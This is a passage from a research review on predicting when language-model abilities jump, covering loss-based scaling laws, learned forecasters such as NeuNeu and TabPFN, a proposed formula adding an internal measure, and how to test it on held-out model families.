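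Public test scores can also mislead when models have been trained on the test tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 paper on observational scaling, notes that such training can make performance look more predictable and that it distorts comparisons between older and newer models.

### Learning the curve from past runs

In the review by Lourie and colleagues, only 39% of tasks followed a simple function of loss. In response, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a small transformer, NeuNeu, trained to continue the accuracy curves of other models. The paper uses 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 sets of training text. NeuNeu's inputs are a model's accuracy at earlier checkpoints, the compute between those checkpoints, and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

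Given the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks. A logistic scaling law had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss.

The gap was widest on unfamiliar designs. NeuNeu had learned only from transformers with up to a billion parameters, but the tests included Pythia models with up to 12 billion and OLMo-Hybrid, which combines attention with layers that update a running state. On these models, the logistic law's error was about four times as high as on new seeds of familiar models, while NeuNeu had the lowest error of any method. NeuNeu also did well on 13 tasks withheld from its training.

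To find out which information mattered, they trained versions of NeuNeu with less of it. The average errors on four of the tests, in percentage points, were:

| Test | Logistic law | Accuracy history only | History and average token probability | History and every token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
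| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Replacing the logistic law with a flexible predictor that used the run's past accuracy accounted for about 90% of the improvement. The individual token probabilities contributed the other 10%. The logistic law did not use the new run's early scores, so the 90% includes the benefits of both a flexible curve and those scores.

To be useful, internal measures therefore have to improve on a predictor that already has the run's own history, and even detailed information about the run's loss adds little to that on average. But that average covers every kind of task. If a score stays at chance for the first 20% of training, its history contains almost nothing to extrapolate, and other information could matter more.

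Weighting tokens by their relevance can make the loss more informative. *Capability Salience Vector*, a 2025 paper, does this because models with the same average loss can have different test scores.

Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, also predicted the results of training runs from records of earlier ones. They used TabPFN, a general-purpose model that takes a table of finished runs and predicts the result of a new one without retraining. On models larger than any in the table, its average error over ten tests was 1.62 percentage points, compared with 3.40 for decision trees given the same records. Without information about the training text, the error in predicting these larger models' loss rose nearly eightfold.

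Their most demanding test was a forecast of a public run that was still under way, a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters. On 25 August 2026 they froze a forecast based on four smaller runs and five loss readings from the first 3.84% of the large run. A month later they compared it with 14 new readings, which reached 14.6% of the way through training:

| Forecast | Information about the large run | Average error in loss |
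|---|---|---|
| The project's official scaling law | None | 0.0576 |
| TabPFN | None | 0.0788 |
| TabPFN | Five early loss readings | 0.0216 |

Without the early readings, TabPFN did worse than the ordinary scaling law, so the improvement came from observing the run itself. Shifting the official curve to pass through the same five readings might have produced much of the same gain.

### A formula with an internal measure

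An internal measure can enter the same kind of S-curve that Bhagia and colleagues used to convert loss into accuracy. The simplest way is to let the measure move the curve's midpoint:

score = b + a / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀ − γz)))

As before, L is the loss, b is the guessing score, a is the possible rise above b, and k is the steepness, which is now positive. L₀ is the midpoint for an average model. The formula adds z, the internal measure, and γ, the strength of its effect. If γ is 0, the formula reduces to an ordinary loss-based forecast.

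z should be the part of the measure that loss does not explain, so that it shows what the measure adds. To calculate it, a researcher can fit a line that predicts the measure from loss, subtract the prediction from each model's actual value, and divide by the typical size of the remainder. For example, if the line predicts a modularity of 0.30 for a model whose actual modularity is 0.34, and the typical remainder is 0.04, the model's z is 1.

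After this subtraction, γ shows what the measure adds among models with the same loss. The subtraction does not itself improve the forecast. If the relationship is a straight line, the formula can make exactly the same predictions from the raw measure by adjusting its other constants.

As an invented example, take a test with four options, so that b = 0.25 and a = 0.75, and let k = 10, L₀ = 2.0 and γ = 0.1. At a loss of 2.05, the predicted score is 53% if z = 0 and 72% if z = 1. At other losses the effect can be much smaller:

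| Loss | Score if z = −1 | Score if z = 0 | Score if z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 25.2% | 25.5% | 26.3% |
| 2.20 | 29% | 34% | 45% |
| 2.05 | 39% | 53% | 72% |
| 1.80 | 80% | 91% | 96% |

The first row shows why small models may not reveal γ. At a loss of 2.50, raising z from 0 to 1 changes the score by only 0.8 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.4 points on a 1,000-question test. Researchers would need models near the jump, a much larger test, or a score that registers rare successes, such as PassUntil's.

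A γ of 0.1 would also be a very large effect. A model with z = 1 would reach any given score at a loss 0.1 higher than an average model would. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens by 0.1 takes about three times the parameters and three times the tokens, or nearly nine times the compute.

Smaller values are likely for many measures, because Lourie and colleagues found that models with the same training data and the same loss had a similar distribution of abilities, even when they chose the architecture at random. The most likely exceptions are cases where models are known to differ despite similar losses, such as the mixture-of-experts models of Nakamura and colleagues and the differently seeded runs of Zhao and colleagues.

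The formula needs another interpretation for runs with different seeds. If each run either fails and scores 25% or succeeds and scores 100%, no run will score near 53%. The fraction 1 / (1 + exp(…)) then gives the probability of success, which in the example is 38% at z = 0 and 62% at z = 1. The predicted scores of 53% and 72% are averages over many runs.

### Finding z before the model exists

Forecasters can predict a large model's loss from its size and training tokens, but they have no such formula for z. They can either extrapolate z from smaller models or measure it early in the large model's training.

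Extrapolation may be possible for some measures. Li and Liu predicted how the overall size of a network's weights would change during training, using only its settings and the records of other runs. For the runs they plotted, their predictions matched the rise and later decline, but not the exact timing or height of the peak. Modularity and synergy may be harder to predict, since both can depend on the training data and the stage of training.

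If z follows a formula in N and D, substituting it into the score formula produces another formula in N and D. The new formula might describe the jump better than the original curve, but even if the extrapolation is accurate, it adds no information about a particular run and gives every seed the same forecast. An extrapolated z is more likely to help in comparisons between recipes, where it could explain part of the family effect in the models of Maia Polo and colleagues.

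Errors in z also matter most near the jump. In the invented example, at a loss of 2.05, an error of 1 in z moves the forecast from 53% to either 39% or 72%, depending on the error's direction. At the steepest point of that curve, an error of 0.02 nats in the predicted loss changes the forecast by nearly 4 percentage points. Li and Liu's loss forecast for the large run was off by about that many nats.

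Measuring z at an early checkpoint gives information about the actual run, including the effect of its random seed. A reading at 4% of training takes little compute, whereas waiting until 20% uses a fifth of the training compute before giving a forecast. The reading must also stay relevant as training continues. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Howe found that the best induction head's prefix-matching score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. Gu and colleagues found that more modular networks were more accurate early in training but less accurate later, so γ might change sign between checkpoints.

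A forecast that uses an early reading of z also has to be more accurate than a stronger baseline, one that uses loss and accuracy, because these are easier to measure at the same checkpoint. Five loss readings cut TabPFN's error on the large run by almost three-quarters.

### Testing whether z helps

A forecaster can test whether z improves predictions by making two sets of forecasts that differ only in whether they use z, then comparing their errors on models that were not used in the fit. Both sets should use everything else the forecaster would know: model size, number of training tokens, training data, design and, if z comes from an early checkpoint, the loss and accuracy at that checkpoint. If both sets omit one of these, z may reduce the error only because it correlates with what was omitted.

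The measure z is most likely to stand in for training progress. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) reports that errors in a model's internal representations shrank smoothly along with its prediction errors over about 30 million training steps. The paper claims only a correlation. Such a measure would predict ability well on its own but might add nothing to a fit that already includes loss and the number of steps.

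*A Step Towards Forgetting*, a 2026 study of forgetting, shows how to set up the comparison. Its simplest predictor uses five quantities: the current losses on two tasks, their latest changes and the logarithm of the training step. The next predictor adds one internal quantity, based on the gradient and the optimiser's recent history. Larger versions use 25 and 45 quantities. Because the simplest predictor already includes the training step, any improvement from adding the internal quantity can't be due merely to its tracking time. To test for advance warning, the researchers gave the predictors only information from one update earlier and fitted them without the runs being predicted.

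Whole model families should also be held out of the fit, because a test on families already in it can miss large errors on new ones. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, another 2026 study, compared several forecasters on 13 families of training runs. When the training data included every family, a forecaster using a snapshot of the network did about as well late in training as one using a compact summary, with errors of 0.279 and 0.288. When the researchers held families out and trained on only 100 runs, the snapshot forecaster failed badly on two of the held-out families, and its average error rose to 70, compared with 0.418 for the compact summary.

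The held-out families should include models larger than any in the fit, because the forecast is meant to predict a jump at a larger scale, and models of the same size can't show whether a measure extrapolates. Holding out only large models, as Ruan and colleagues mostly did, does not show whether the measure works on a new family.

Models from the same family also count for less than their number suggests. If n models come in families of m, and the forecast errors within a family have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

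n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. For example, 100 models in ten families with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 12 independent ones. Cai and colleagues built this into their theory, which guarantees accurate estimates as the number of families grows, not the number of models in each. They do count a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families, so their total of 170 overstates the independent evidence. When they tested a model, however, they removed its derivatives of the same size from the fit.

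A small number of families limits what any comparison can show. Even if z were useless, adding it would by chance improve forecasts for every held-out family one time in eight with three families, and one time in 32 with five. Howe's previous-token head preceded copying in three families of public models. In four of five sets of checkpoints, it also gave an earlier signal than the best loss threshold Howe could find in hindsight. The consistent order is encouraging, but three families are too few to measure how much the head would improve forecasts elsewhere.

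Running several seeds per setting would show how much room there is for z to improve the forecast. Suppose scores typically vary by 5 percentage points between runs that differ only in seed. A forecast based on the settings alone then cannot have a typical error below 5 points. If adding z lowers the error to 3 points, z has explained 64% of the variance that the settings could not (1 − 3²/5²). If z does not predict the differences between seeds, any benefit across families may come from differences in data or design that researchers could have recorded directly.

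The rules that follow from Howe's work still apply, including fixing every constant in advance. Researchers can also shuffle z between families and refit the formula many times. If the shuffled values often help as much as the real ones, the improvement came from having an extra constant to adjust.

### The closest test so far

The study closest to this comparison concerns image classifiers. In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to stop unpromising training runs early without losing the best one. They predicted each network's final accuracy from its accuracy and loss so far, from simple statistics of its weights (such as their average, variance and range), or from both.

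They applied these forecasts to recorded training runs, repeatedly dropping the networks with the lowest predicted accuracy. They then measured how much worse the best surviving network was than the best in the original group:

| Information used for ranking | Accuracy lost, varied groups | Accuracy lost, similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 6.43 points | 0.51 points |
| Accuracy and loss history | 0.51 points | 0.40 points |
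| Weight statistics | 0.18 points | 0.60 points |
| History and weight statistics | 0.17 points | 0.54 points |

The varied groups contained larger networks of different widths, and their final accuracies varied a lot. In these groups, adding weight statistics to the history reduced the loss by a further 0.34 points (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.51). It also raised the share of the best networks that survived, from 20% to 72%. In the other groups, where the networks were smaller and mostly reached similar accuracy, adding the statistics made the result slightly worse.

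Weight statistics therefore gave better forecasts than a run's history in the harder cases, as z is supposed to do. But Städeli and colleagues warn that the statistics may partly reveal the network's settings. In one group where the networks differed in width, a forecast using weight statistics was almost perfect at choosing the best networks to keep, but a developer already knows the width. They say the comparison also needs a forecast that is given the settings directly.

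They also trained and tested each forecaster on networks from the same group, so the results do not show whether it would work on a new family. They did not repeat the experiments with several random seeds, and they predicted final accuracy on images, not the timing of a jump.

### Modularity and synergy in a fit

No published study appears to have added a measured modularity or synergy score to a scaling-law fit and tested the result on held-out models. Researchers have added sparsity and expert size, but these are forms of modularity that designers choose before training, not measurements of the modules a network develops. Boopathy and colleagues also studied built-in modules, deriving how they change the amount of data a network needs. Riedl and Rosas offer conjectures about synergy and ability but do not fit a scaling law.

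A result that Riedl and Rosas describe suggests a single z might not be enough. Groups of ten language-model agents had to propose numbers that added up to a hidden target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted a group's success, but the interaction between them did. Groups did better when their members had both a shared aim and different roles. If something similar held inside a network, researchers would need a term for the product of synergy and redundancy as well as a separate term for each. But with few families, every extra term makes it more likely that the fit improves by chance.

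Researchers could run a first test on public checkpoints, without any new training. The DataDecide collection, which supplied NeuNeu's training runs, covers 25 sets of training text at several model sizes, with three seeds per setting. Researchers could calculate modularity and synergy at an early checkpoint of each model, then test whether either measure improves forecasts for models trained on sets left out of the fit.

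Researchers might not have to measure every model, which would help when a measure takes a lot of compute. In one analysis, Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47.

This test could show only jumps that happen below a billion parameters, because the runs in NeuNeu's training set are no larger than that. It would also provide little evidence about new architectures. To cover those, researchers would have to add other public model families, such as Pythia and OLMo.
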